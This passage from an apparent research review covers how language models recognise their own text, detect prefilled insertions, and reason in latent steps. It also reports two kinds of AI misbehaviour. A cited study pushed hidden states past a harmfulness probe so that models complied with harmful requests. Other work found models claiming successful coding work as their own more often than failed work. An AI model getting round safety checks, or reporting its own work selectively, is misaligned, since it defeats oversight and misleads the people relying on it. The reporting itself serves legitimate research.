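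The criticism applies less to the prefill experiment, because an unrelated concept should also weaken confident answers. The forum post itself accepts that some models use earlier representations to judge whether a prefill was theirs. Another objection is that adding the concept of bread might lead the model to associate "bread" with the sentence without making it intend to say the word. Someone who smells bread while reading about a clock could say "bread" and mean it. The model's ability to copy out the sentence doesn't rule this out.

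### A stored intention or unsurprising text

These experiments have two possible interpretations. A model may check its output against a stored intention, or it may only detect that the text is unsurprising. These are more similar than they sound, because detecting surprising text requires a prediction to compare it with, and Lindsey uses "intention" to mean the model's earlier prediction of its own output. In the assistant's turn, the sampler draws from the model's predictions, so predicting "Paris" as the next word and being about to write it are nearly the same thing.

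The text being unsurprising explains much of the entropy result. It explains explicit judgments less well, partly because the cache swap changed verdicts without using the surprise directions. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) also reports that Llama 3.1 70B claimed its own one-sentence summaries with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88, but almost never claimed famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, which it predicts with very low entropy. If low entropy were enough, it should have claimed these too.

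However, Llama claimed to have written a base model's summaries about as often as its own, so it seems to judge whether it could have written a text rather than whether it did. Expected uncertainty also affects these claims. When G. steered early layers along a direction associated with entropy, Llama claimed nearly every summary at one extreme of steering and almost none at the other, whether Llama or people had written them. *AwarenessBench* (2026) calls this kind of self-recognition "amnesic", meaning it relies on statistical regularities instead of memory.

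The case for a stored intention rests mainly on Lindsey's timing control, which shows that something computed before the word affects whether the model accepts it. But in Bratman's sense, an intention settles a question and rules out conflicting options, and a stored prediction needn't do either. If the model gave "Paris" and "Rome" equal probability, it would have equal grounds for accepting a typed "Rome" and a sampled one. The prediction records what the model was inclined to write before sampling, so it can't show which word was sampled.

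### Ownership by position in the chat

Models usually don't have to infer authorship from the wording, because the chat format labels each message. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the same neutral texts in the assistant's turn, the user's turn or a system message. The tested model may not have generated any of them.

In 13 of 25 open-weight models, internal states distinguished the assistant's version from the other two. When asked, seven of those 13 models and none of the other 12 identified the message as their own. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, assigned a probability of 0.77 to "you" as the author when the text was in the assistant's turn, and at most 0.07 when the same text was elsewhere.

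Li and colleagues then edited this internal mark by changing eight directions in each layer. In all seven set-ups they tested, removing the mark reduced the rate of "you" answers to 0.07 or less. Editing the same number of random directions had much less effect. Adding the mark to a user's message made the models more likely to claim that message as their own, though the size of the effect varied widely.

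The mark can also affect what a model does. In a number-guessing game, one message announced that its writer would set the secret number. The models that passed a preliminary test usually acted as the setter when the message was in the assistant's turn and as the guesser when it was in the user's turn. Editing the mark could shift them toward the other role.

So a model can treat text as its own because of the text's position in the context, even if a researcher wrote it. A model can also deny writing text that it generated. G. had Llama write summaries as various characters and then asked it, without a character prompt, whether it had written them. Llama claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with a probability of 0.05, although the same network had written both. It seems to recognize the assistant character's style rather than the output of its own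 sampler.

This could help explain why Gemma stuck to a visible answer when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own but not when it was attributed to another model. How the prompt labels the answer may matter more than who produced it.

### From recognition to commitment

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested how well newer models detect prefills and whether they act on what they detect. They used low-stakes questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it preferred indie games or blockbusters, and inserted text arguing for the other option. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35% of these insertions, depending on where the text was placed, and never disowned text that had not been tampered with. With the most helpful prompting, it caught 95% of insertions into its reasoning. But when models only had to continue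 a conversation, they almost never pointed out that someone had replaced one of their turns.

Detecting an insertion and resisting it were largely separate. When the inserted text began the answer, Opus 4.5 identified the text as not its own in 28% of trials but still followed the inserted preference. In other trials, it returned to its usual preference but accepted the inserted text as its own. Changes in style mainly affected detection, and conflict with the model's preferences mainly affected resistance.

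Keshet's requirement of self-attributed action, that an agent take its actions as its own and answer for them, would connect these two abilities. A person who says "I never agreed to that" normally has a reason to stop acting on the agreement, but Opus 4.5 often disowned the text without changing what it did. Wang and colleagues also found that some models were more likely to claim coding work as their own when it succeeded than when it failed. This is a poor basis for responsibility, because responsibility matters most when something has gone wrong.

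Mistakes about authorship don't by themselves rule out normative commitment, since a person who mistakes a forged signature for their own can still make promises. The harder problem is that most of these experiments test whether models recognize text as their own, but don't involve any obligation. Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as intended, but this didn't require it to do anything. The number-guessing game comes closer to testing commitment because the models took on the role announced in their turn, although they hadn't made the announcement themselves.

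Suppose a model promises in writing to book the cheaper flight, and someone inserts the same promise at the same point in an otherwise identical conversation. The two contexts are then identical, so the model is equally likely in both to keep the promise, disown it or repair a breach. An ordinary model can therefore treat a promise in its record as binding, but it can't be bound specifically by having made it. A company also honors contracts that none of its current staff remember signing, but it can investigate whether a signature is genuine. To check whether it made a promise, a model would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as a log of what its sampler drew.

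## Whether Coconut's hidden states really keep options open

Hao and colleagues argue that Coconut avoids committing too early to a single line of reasoning because its latent phase selects no tokens. Leaving out the tokens makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the flight puzzle, a model with several continuous thoughts might keep Paris and Rome open until it finds the dead end in Oslo. It might instead settle on Rome at the second thought without writing anything. Or it might get "Lima" directly from the prompt, with the thoughts making no difference. The answer is the same in all three cases, so researchers have had to read, replace and delete the thoughts to tell the cases apart.

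### The curriculum and the accuracy results

Hao and colleagues started with GPT-2 and trained it on complete written solutions. They then replaced the written steps with continuous thoughts, one step at a time, starting with the first. At stage $k$ of the training on ProsQA, $k$ thoughts replaced the first $k$ steps, and the model learned to write the remaining steps. After six stages, only the thoughts and the answer were left. The training penalized errors only in the remaining text, so a thought only had to help predict that text and didn't have to reproduce the step it replaced.

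A ProsQA problem consists of a list of facts, such as "Every shumpus is a rempus", and a question, such as whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The facts form a graph like the map of flights, with 23 nodes and 36 links on average, and only one of the two candidates is reachable from Tom. Hao and colleagues compared Coconut with written reasoning, with a model that answered directly, and with several altered versions of Coconut. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

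| Training | ProsQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 77.5 | 42.9 |
| Direct answer, no reasoning | 76.7 | 16.5 |
| Coconut | 97.0 | 34.1 |
| Coconut without the curriculum | 76.1 | 14.4 |
| Curriculum with pause tokens instead of thoughts | 96.6 | 24.1 |
| Curriculum with nothing in place of the removed steps | 95.5 | 21.6 |

The claim that latent reasoning avoids premature commitment comes from the ProsQA results, where Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points. However, the version with pause tokens did nearly as well. A pause token is the same symbol for every question, so although the network still computes something at its position, the symbol carries no result from one step to the next. Even the version with nothing in place of the removed steps reached 95.5%, while continuous thoughts without the curriculum did no better than answering directly. So nearly all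 of the gain on ProsQA seems to come from the curriculum. On GSM8K, however, continuous thoughts beat pause tokens by 10 points.

Early mistakes may well have hurt the model that reasoned in writing. It often claimed links that didn't exist or followed a real path to the wrong node, and none of the versions that did well on ProsQA wrote out their reasoning. But the pause-token version avoided such mistakes without feeding any hidden state back, so little of the improvement is left for superposition to explain.

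All runs used greedy decoding, so the comparison doesn't test random sampling. Sampling several chains per question might have explored branches that the single written chain missed. The comparison is also an imperfect test of the effect of discreteness, because the model that reasoned in writing didn't go through the curriculum.

Larger models gained less from Coconut. Llama 3.2 3B scored 26.0% on GSM8K when answering directly and 31.7% with Coconut, while Llama 3 8B rose from 42.2% to 43.6%. Hao and colleagues suggest that extensive training on language makes the switch to latent reasoning harder.

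### A favorite that the model later abandons

The best-known evidence that Coconut searches several branches comes from a single ProsQA question about Alex. Four categories are one step from Alex: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. Hao and colleagues ended the latent phase after one thought, made the model continue in words, and calculated the probability that it would name each category next. Lempus had the highest probability, at 0.33. When they allowed two thoughts, the highest was 0.87 for rorpus, which lies beyond grimpus.

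So the model moved away from "lempus", which initially had the highest probability. A greedy written chain with the same initial probabilities would have put that word into the context and continued from there. On this question, the model that reasoned in writing reached a dead end and then invented a link, "Every yumpus is a rempus", to continue.

Across the test questions, the model usually spread probability over several candidates after the first thought and concentrated it more after the second. It also judged nodes more accurately when they were close to the end of a branch, so waiting to choose a branch can help it avoid dead ends.

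The example shows that the leading option changed, but it doesn't show that the first thought kept grimpus open as an option. A probability of 0.33 for the leading option expresses uncertainty, and an ordinary model is often just as uncertain right before the sampler picks a word. The prompt was also still in the context at the second thought, so the network could have worked out the route again from the listed facts, without using anything the first thought contained about grimpus.

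*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* tests this by repeating the measurement on a GPT-2 model trained with pause tokens. That model showed the same pattern as Coconut, with the probability of correct nodes rising and the entropy falling at each step, even though it had no continuous thoughts in which to pass along a set of candidates. In a Coconut model trained on a less orderly mix of stages, the candidates' probability instead faded at greater depth, but the model still answered 96.0% of the questions correctly. The pattern is therefore neither specific to continuous thoughts nor necessary for high accuracy.

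### Models that have the answer before the first thought

In *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026), Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach looked for superposition in pretrained models fine-tuned with Coconut's curriculum, small networks trained from scratch, and unmodified models that use Soft Thinking.

The fine-tuned models were GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. After training each on ProsQA, the researchers deleted all the continuous thoughts and checked to which of the two candidate answers the model assigned the higher probability. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. GPT-2 scored 99.0% both with and without its thoughts.

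Rizvi-Martel and colleagues examined what the thoughts contained by applying the network's output matrix to the hidden states, a technique called the logit lens, and comparing the probabilities of the nodes in the graph. In the model that reasoned in writing, the correct next node was the most probable at first, and the final answer overtook it only at the last step. In the Coconut model, the final answer was already the most probable before the first thought and remained so throughout. They conclude that the network finds the answer in one pass over the question and then copies it from thought to thought.

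However, the model needed its thoughts to answer 17 of the 500 test questions correctly. On these questions, the final answer had only about 25–35% of the probability during the latent phase, so the thoughts may have helped the model work out the answer in a small minority of cases.

It's surprising that GPT-2 could solve a search problem in one pass. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, offer evidence that it often wasn't following the route at all. For the 405 of 500 test questions where it was possible, they changed one link in the graph so that the other candidate became the correct answer, like redirecting the flight from Cairo so that it lands in Tokyo instead of Lima. A search program confirmed that the answer had changed.

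Among the original questions each model answered correctly, the model that reasoned in writing also gave the new correct answer after the edit in 72.5% of cases, compared with 16.6% for Coconut and 0.3% for a model trained to answer directly.

Coconut lost much of this ability partway through the curriculum. As the number of latent steps went from two to three, its accuracy on the original questions rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, but the share of cases in which it followed the edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Accuracy, the usual measure, did not show that the model was becoming less responsive to the route. When Jin and colleagues delayed the move to three steps, the loss came later, which suggests that the move caused it.

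In a control with 345 questions, the model's accuracy was 96.8% after edits that left the answer unchanged and 20.9% after edits that reversed it. Guessing would have given 50%, so the model was usually giving the old answer rather than answering at random. One edit leaves most of the links around that answer in place, and the model may have learned to rely on those links instead of tracing the path.

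### Small networks trained from scratch

The best evidence for superposition comes from networks with no earlier training on language. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained such networks on a simplified ProsQA with a 40-symbol vocabulary. In the two-layer version, the correct next node usually had the highest probability during the latent phase, but its wrong neighbors kept a substantial share of the probability. This was also true when the network had first learned to write out the steps.

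These networks also depended on their thoughts. The table gives the average accuracy over three training runs, in percent.

| Layers | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0 | 30.9 |
| 4 | 96.9 | 33.2 |
| 8 | 83.4 | 67.9 |
| 12 | 71.7 | 54.4 |

Deeper networks relied on the thoughts less, probably because they could do more of the computation in a single pass. The results for four and twelve layers varied greatly between runs, and one of the four-layer networks scored 61.8% without thoughts.

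The width of the network's vectors mattered more than its number of layers. A two-layer network with vectors of 64 dimensions instead of 768 scored about 65% and hardly used its continuous thoughts. This fits the proof by Zhu and colleagues, which requires wide vectors.

These networks were trained to output the $i$-th node on the route after $i$ thoughts. With no thoughts, a network may output an earlier node instead of one of the two candidates, which would explain why the two-layer networks scored well below 50%. Deleting the thoughts may therefore lower scores by changing the task as well as by removing information.

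Zhu and colleagues measured how the options narrow. They calculated the inner product between each continuous thought and the embeddings of different groups of nodes, which is larger when the thought points more strongly toward a group. At the first step, the average was 6.4 to 6.8 for nodes on the best route, 5.1 to 5.4 for all nodes the search had just reached, and slightly below zero for unreachable nodes. By the fourth step, it was about 9 for the best route and just over 2 for the newly reached nodes. The three training runs gave similar results. So these networks first give the alternatives considerable weight and then increasingly favor one route, much as in the equation where a small lean toward Paris grows until Rome is no longer possible.

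The comparison doesn't show whether pretraining caused the difference between these networks and the fine-tuned ones, because the two groups also differed in vocabulary, in task format and in what each thought had to predict.

### Mixtures in unmodified models

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested Soft Thinking, which feeds mixtures of token embeddings back into the model, on Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B. At regular intervals, they replaced the mixture with the embedding of its most probable token and compared the hidden states that each produced. These were almost identical in direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 out of a maximum of 1.

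One reason is that the mixtures usually gave most of their weight to one token. The weights had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about the same as a split of 96% to 4% between two tokens. Even when the researchers gave 3, 10 or 15 tokens equal weight, the hidden states became nearly the same as for the top token alone by the middle layers.

They trace the collapse to pretraining. In Pythia-1B, a model whose developers published versions from many points in training, even mixtures of unrelated tokens led to a confident next-token prediction in the final layers. Predictions from a copy with random weights stayed uncertain, and confidence grew gradually during pretraining. But a confident next-token prediction doesn't prove that the network has dropped an option. The word "is" could follow either "Paris" or "Rome", so a network that kept both options could still predict it confidently. The close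 match between the hidden states is better evidence of collapse.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that the mixtures often combined punctuation marks or prepositions. Many of them, such as a mixture of a parenthesis and a brace, therefore didn't contain rival lines of reasoning.

### Steering thoughts and swapping them between questions

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared continuous thoughts with written steps in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on ProntoQA, a set of logic questions similar to ProsQA but with fewer distracting branches.

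In one test, they gave the models harmful requests. They trained a probe to distinguish harmful from safe instructions in the hidden states, then pushed the states just far enough for the probe to classify them as safe. They counted a push as successful if the model then complied. Pushing the written steps succeeded in 50% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 58% for Llama 2 7B, while pushing the continuous thoughts succeeded in 5% and 0%. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the difference was small (12% and 10%).

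In a second test, they replaced the reasoning for one question with the reasoning from another. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Swapping the written steps lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.3%, but swapping the continuous thoughts lowered it only from 71.3% to 69.9%. Across the four models, swapping changed 53–75% of the answers for written steps and 8–23% for continuous thoughts.

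Zhang and colleagues conclude that the continuous thoughts are placeholders. That is largely right for these models on MMLU. But the models had learned to use continuous thoughts only on ProntoQA, so it isn't surprising that the thoughts contributed little to questions about law or medicine. A model trained to use them on MMLU might behave differently.

Their other experiments tested whether the model learned shortcuts. They used Coconut to train Llama 3 8B on MMLU questions for which the correct option was C about 75% of the time. The model then chose C in about 70% of its mistakes, compared with roughly 30% after training on balanced data. They also trained it on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, with a long passage about the correct answer before each question. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the test questions came with such a passage, 13% when they had no passage, and almost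 zero when the passage described a wrong answer.

Any network may learn a bias this strong, and Zhang and colleagues didn't train a written-reasoning model on the same data for comparison. They point out that the first round of training used only written reasoning, and that errors toward the planted answer jumped from 20% to nearly 100% in the second, which introduced continuous thoughts. But the second round also gave the model more practice on the biased data. The experiment shows that Coconut doesn't protect a model from shortcuts, but it doesn't show that Coconut causes them.

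### Arithmetic, where the thoughts matter more

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* reports that deleting Coconut's thoughts barely changed its accuracy on ProsQA (from 98.0% to 97.8%) but lowered it from 35.7% to 7.7% on GSM8K. Deleting the thoughts also lowered GSM8K accuracy from 41.8% to 25.6% for CODI, a method that trains a latent reasoner to match the hidden states of a model that reasons in writing.

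If accuracy drops when researchers delete a model's latent thoughts, that doesn't prove the thoughts contain anything specific to the question. *CALR* (2026) describes a visual latent reasoner whose accuracy fell from 0.43 to 0.01 when the researchers removed its latent vectors, but was 0.42 when they substituted vectors from a different example. The model needed vectors in those positions, but they didn't have to come from the same question.

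On GSM8K, though, the content of the thoughts does seem to matter. In another experiment in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, the researchers gave the model a different question but replaced its thoughts with those from the original question. This moved the output strongly toward the original answer. On ProsQA, restoring the original thoughts had no such effect, but restoring the original hidden states at the prompt's tokens did.

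Part of the contrast comes from the answer format. Jin and colleagues trained two Coconut models on the same GSM8K problems, one to choose between the correct number and a wrong one, and the other to write the number itself. They replaced the thoughts with noise at different points in training. As training went on, this changed fewer of the multiple-choice model's answers and more of the other model's. Coconut was more accurate than written reasoning only on the multiple-choice version, where its thoughts were losing influence.

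Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested how much individual latent thoughts affect the answer. They used Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen3-4B, all with six latent steps. They set one thought to zero, let the model compute the rest, and counted how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, this changed 10–20% of answers or more in several models. On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it usually changed fewer than 10%. Zeroing some of the middle steps changed more answers than zeroing the steps before or after them.

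They also stopped the latent phase early and made the model answer. On CommonsenseQA, most of the answers the model would ever get right were available within the first few steps. On GSM8K, later steps kept adding correct answers, up to the sixth step in some models.

Zeroing can exaggerate the importance of a thought, because a vector of zeros may be unlike anything in the network's training. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to choose chess moves after latent reasoning. Replacing the thoughts with a fixed vector or random noise made no measurable difference to the share of legal moves, and removing them lowered it only slightly. But replacing them with exact zeros reduced it to 1%, or to 9% after the model had been trained with reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues compared six kinds of replacement in one model and found that the same steps stood out, although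 weaker replacements changed fewer answers, so their ranking of steps is more reliable than their percentages.

Even where thoughts matter, they may not hold competing options. In arithmetic, their useful content is often an intermediate result. Hao and colleagues translated a first thought into words and found that it corresponded to quantities needed later in the calculation. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* reports that individual thoughts on GSM8K rarely contained two different intermediate results. The model may need a thought that stores "180 employees" for the next step, even though storing that number doesn't postpone any decision.

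### When rival answers stop competing

Li and colleagues studied competition between answers directly, using yes/no questions from a set called StrategyQA. One example asks whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal. They sampled several answers to each question and kept the questions that produced both a "yes" and a "no". At each latent step $t$, they measured how much support the weaker answer had:

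$$SS(t) = \min\big(p_{\text{yes}}(t),\, p_{\text{no}}(t)\big).$$

An even split gives 0.5, and a split of 0.9 to 0.1 gives 0.1.

The result depended on how they measured the probabilities. When they made the model complete a standard answer sentence, the score was low from the first step, so the model already leaned clearly toward one answer. A probe on the hidden state gave a much higher score, which dropped only at the last step. They conclude that the output leans toward an answer early while the hidden states preserve the alternative until late.

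This would be a mixture of silent commitment and postponement, but there are other explanations. A probe that can't read the answer also splits its probability between "yes" and "no", so the high early scores may show that the probe was weak, not that both answers were competing. The choice of questions also matters, because Li and colleagues kept the questions that produced both answers, which are those on which the model was least certain.

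An alternative that can be read from a hidden state also isn't necessarily still open. Someone who has booked a flight to Rome can still name Paris as the city they turned down. To show that an alternative is open, researchers would have to find that modestly pushing the hidden state toward it at that step could change the outcome. If they repeated this at every step, the point where such pushes stopped working would locate the commitment better than a probe can.

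### Which models postpone commitment

The small, wide networks trained from scratch on graph problems are the clearest case of postponing a choice. They depend on their continuous thoughts to solve the problems, and the early thoughts give weight to several branches. But even these networks give the correct route more weight from the start and narrow the alternatives before they answer.

Pretrained models fine-tuned on ProsQA mostly settle on an answer while processing the question and then bypass the latent steps, instead of keeping options open. The experiment that restored hidden states from another run located this early decision in the prompt's positions, not in the thoughts. The decision resembles a causal commitment made before the model writes anything, although a shortcut may have produced it. In normal operation, the thoughts have close to zero influence on this task, although *Observable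 Patterns Are Not Explanations* reports that amplifying certain directions in them many times over could change answers.

On open-ended arithmetic, fine-tuned models use their thoughts mainly to carry results forward, and it isn't clear that they are weighing alternatives. Whether a model uses its thoughts also depends on how it was trained. The Coconut model trained on a less orderly mix of stages improved from 30.8% to 39.1% on GSM8K when the researchers deleted its thoughts.

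Training could perhaps push models to actually postpone choices, but there seems to be a tradeoff. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) finds that latent states can represent several possibilities, but that models prune and compress them instead of searching systematically. Compared with weaker supervision, stronger supervision of the latent steps made shortcuts less common but left the hidden states with fewer alternatives.

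## Designs that are continuous but random, or discrete but revisable

Coconut differs from ordinary sampling in several ways, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. Other designs separate these properties. Soft Thinking feeds back a weighted mixture of token embeddings, and later versions add random noise to the mixture. Token Maturation adjusts a vector over several steps before turning it into a token. Masked diffusion models with remasking write tokens but can mask them again later.

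In the table, "revisable" means that a later step can change or remove the item itself. (An ordinary model can only contradict "Paris" in later text.)

| | Excludes the other options | Random | Discrete | Revisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Greedy token | yes | no | yes | no |
| Continuous thought in Coconut | not by construction | no | no | no |
| Soft Thinking mixture | not by construction | no | no | no |
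| Soft Thinking mixture with noise | not by construction | yes | no | no |
| Token Maturation, before the vector becomes a token | no | yes, from its starting point | no | yes |
| Masked diffusion with remasking | until withdrawn | yes | yes | yes |

### Soft Thinking and the path it follows

*Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) changes only the reasoning phase of existing models, without retraining them. At each step, a filter drops the unlikely tokens, and the next input is a probability-weighted mixture of the remaining tokens' embeddings. Once the end-of-reasoning marker becomes the most probable token, the model writes its answer in the ordinary way. Because models never see such mixtures in training, they can break down and start repeating themselves. To limit this, a rule called Cold Stop ends the reasoning early if the entropy stays low for a set number of steps.

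On three sets of math problems and one of science questions, Soft Thinking raised QwQ-32B's average accuracy from 83.8% to 86.3% and shortened its output by 11.6%. Most of the gain came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, and Soft Thinking's lead over greedy decoding there was one problem.

Wu and colleagues, in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, used the same implementation and found no gain. Across eight benchmarks, QwQ-32B averaged 80.1% with Soft Thinking and 82.4% with ordinary sampling. To find out why, they compared the model's next prediction after a mixture with its predictions after each of the two leading tokens alone. The prediction after the mixture was nearly the same as the one after the top token and usually completely different from the one after the second token.

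That result follows partly from the fact that most mixtures give nearly all their weight to one token. In a more informative second test, Wu and colleagues picked steps where the two leading tokens had different meanings and set their weights to 0.6 and 0.4, as with Paris and Rome in the flight puzzle. They then read the intermediate layers with the logit lens. Both continuations gained strength in the first two or three layers, but after that the higher-weighted token's continuation dominated and the other faded.

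So the network can exclude one of two options within a single step, before any sampler runs and without producing a discrete token. Soft Thinking therefore behaves much like greedy decoding, since the network nearly always keeps the more probable option.

### Adding randomness to a continuous step

Wu and colleagues' remedy was to randomize the mixture. Their best method, which uses a technique called Gumbel-Softmax, has three steps:

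1. Take the logarithm of each token's probability $p_i$.
2. Add a separate random number $g_i$ to each, drawn from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution.
3. Divide by a temperature $\tau$ and apply the softmax to get new weights $y_i$ for the mixture.

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((\log p_k + g_k)/\tau\big)}$$

Suppose Paris has a probability of 0.6 and Rome 0.4, and the random numbers are 0.2 for Paris and 1.1 for Rome. With $\tau = 0.5$, the new weights are 0.27 for Paris and 0.73 for Rome. Rome now has the larger weight, though Paris is still in the mixture. Because the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, each token gets the largest weight with its original probability, so Rome does in 40% of draws. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the largest weight approaches 1 and the method becomes ordinary sampling.

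The table shows average accuracy, in percent, across the eight benchmarks.

| Model | Greedy tokens | Sampled tokens | Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.6 | 78.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.6 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.9 | 83.0 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

Adding noise improved Soft Thinking's accuracy by 3 to 7 points. Replacing sampled tokens with noisy mixtures improved accuracy by about one point at most, which could come from tuning, since Wu and colleagues chose $\tau = 0.5$ after trying seven values. In these models, randomness affected accuracy much more than using continuous steps did.

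Noise would also let a latent phase in the "DONE" game hold a secret that differs between identical conversations, which Coconut's latent phase can't do. One run could lean toward 3 and another toward 7 before either wrote "DONE", and a later answer could depend on that leaning if the vectors stayed in the context. This would answer the objection that no choice existed before the reveal, even though no written token recorded the secret. But a random number would still have determined the secret, as in ordinary sampling.

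Randomness is also useful in training. Reinforcement learning needs a model to try different things, and it needs a probability for each. Coconut's latent steps provide neither, but *SofT-GRPO* builds a reinforcement learning method on Gumbel-Softmax mixtures, which provide both.

Training might also teach a model to use more of the mixture. In *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026) compressed written solutions into shorter chains of mixtures and trained models to produce these chains, adding Gumbel noise to the training targets. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 55.8% on four sets of math problems with about 10 latent steps, compared with 53.8% for written chains of about 57 tokens. Without the noise, the latent version averaged 53.2%.

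Deng and colleagues then wrote several alternative solutions to each problem and measured how strongly the model's latent probabilities supported each one. The support was spread over roughly three or four solutions, which counts against the view that mixtures always collapse to one path. But different solutions to a math problem often share numbers and can lead to the same answer, so support for several solutions doesn't necessarily mean the model is representing competing answers. Deng and colleagues also didn't test whether removing one of the supported solutions would change what the model did next.

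### Vectors that become tokens on a schedule

Naparstek (2026), in *Projected Autoregression*, a later version of *Token Maturation*, delays the selection. The model keeps a "liquid tail" of $K$ vectors at the end of the text, which start out random. At every step, it predicts where each vector $\tilde{z}$ should be, $\hat{z}$, and moves the vector part of the way:

$$\tilde{z} \leftarrow \tilde{z} + \eta\,(\hat{z} - \tilde{z}).$$

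Let Paris be (1, 0) and Rome (0, 1), and suppose a vector starts at (0.5, 0.5). If the model predicts (0.9, 0.1) and $\eta$ is 0.5, the vector moves to (0.7, 0.3), and a second step with the same prediction moves it to (0.8, 0.2). If the prediction then shifts toward Rome, the vector can move back. Once the vector reaches the front of the tail, the software permanently replaces it with the nearest token embedding.

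Naparstek trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with the same model trained to select tokens. Each model continued 50 prompts. In the table, lower repetition scores are better, and MAUVE measures how closely the text resembles human writing, where 1 is the best score.

| Method | Repetition | Share of distinct words | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid tail, $K = 16$ | 0.001 | 0.911 | 0.849 |
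| Greedy decoding | 0.480 | 0.314 | 0.218 |
| Greedy decoding with a repetition penalty | 0.000 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| Sampling with top-p 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.693 | 0.946 |

The method avoids the loops that greedy decoding falls into, but the delay contributes little to this. When Naparstek set $K$ to 1, so that each vector became a token after one update, repetition was still only 0.002 and the share of distinct words was 0.888. The text also strayed from the prompts more than the ordinary model's did. One prompt began "In the summer of 1969, humanity achieved something remarkable when", and the model continued with the discovery of two types of life on Earth.

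The vectors also don't settle on a token before they become one. As a vector moves through the tail, the group of nearby tokens gets tighter, but the vector moves toward the middle of that group rather than toward any one token in it. The schedule forces the selection while a few tokens are still candidates.

The final step always takes the nearest token, so the randomness comes from the starting vectors. With $K = 16$, repeated runs of the same prompt shared only about a fifth of their words. A random draw made long before the final step can therefore influence which word that step selects, just as the initial lean of $x$ in the equation influences whether it drifts toward Paris or Rome.

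### Tokens that the model can withdraw

A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks, called masks, and predicts a token for every blank at once. It fills in some of them, predicts the rest again in light of what it has written, and continues until none are left. In the standard procedure, a filled position stays fixed. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) describes such tokens as "locked-in" and proposes turning some of them back into masks. (Many papers also use "remasking" for rules that only decide which blank to fill next and never withdraw anything.)

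Zhou, Wu and Zanette (2026), in *Random Remasking Scales Masked Diffusion Inference*, withdraw tokens at random:

1. The model fills every blank with its most probable token.
2. The software turns a fixed share of all positions, chosen at random, back into masks.
3. The model fills them again, using the tokens that are left.
4. Once the complete answer has come out the same several times in a row, or a budget runs out, the share of withdrawn positions shrinks. The process ends when the share reaches zero.

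Suppose the first attempt at the city prompt gives "Paris, Italy". The model fills in "France" if the software withdraws "Italy", and "Rome" if it withdraws "Paris". Whichever word happens to remain breaks the tie between the cities, even though every selection was greedy.

This raised accuracy from 19.7% to 93.5% on hard Sudoku puzzles and from 86% to 98.5% on a set of logic problems called 3-SAT. Training the model on its own mistakes raised the figures to 97.5% and 99.3%. These tasks suit the method because each part of the answer follows from a few others. For example, a Sudoku cell has only one possible value once the other eight in its row are known.

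"Paris" in the first attempt is a weak causal commitment because it excludes "Rome" only until the software withdraws it. It is better to look for commitment at the point where withdrawing and refilling tokens no longer changes the answer. This resembles the stability tests researchers use on written reasoning, except that here the procedure itself runs the test and acts on the result.

Being able to withdraw a selection doesn't make it less like a choice. Someone who cancels a flight still chose to book it. Howard's requirement of irreversibility fits these designs badly, but Bratman's planners can revise their plans. The reason for a revision matters more. Zhou and colleagues' procedure withdraws correct and incorrect tokens alike. *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) describes a more selective approach in LLaDA2.1, a released diffusion model that rescores the visible tokens after each round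 and overwrites one only if a different token now ranks first with a high enough probability. This is closer to changing one's mind for a reason.

### Filling in the easy words first

Diffusion language models can write the words of a sentence in any order, and they usually start with the ones they are most confident about. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this postpones words such as "Therefore" and "Since", which often determine where an argument goes. When the model returns to such a blank, the text after it is already in place and leaves little doubt about which word fits. The entropy at these words was much lower than when the same model wrote from left to right. The paper compares choosing these words late to bridging a gap to a conclusion the model has already fixed.

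The effect appeared with many attempts at each problem. With one attempt, the flexible order was often at least as accurate as the left-to-right order. With 1,024 attempts at each problem in a programming benchmark, 21.3% of the problems were solved only in the left-to-right runs, and 0.6% only in the flexible ones. *Fork-dLLM* (2026) reports that steps at which no blank had a confident prediction produced about an eighth of the tokens but nearly half of the total uncertainty, measured as entropy.

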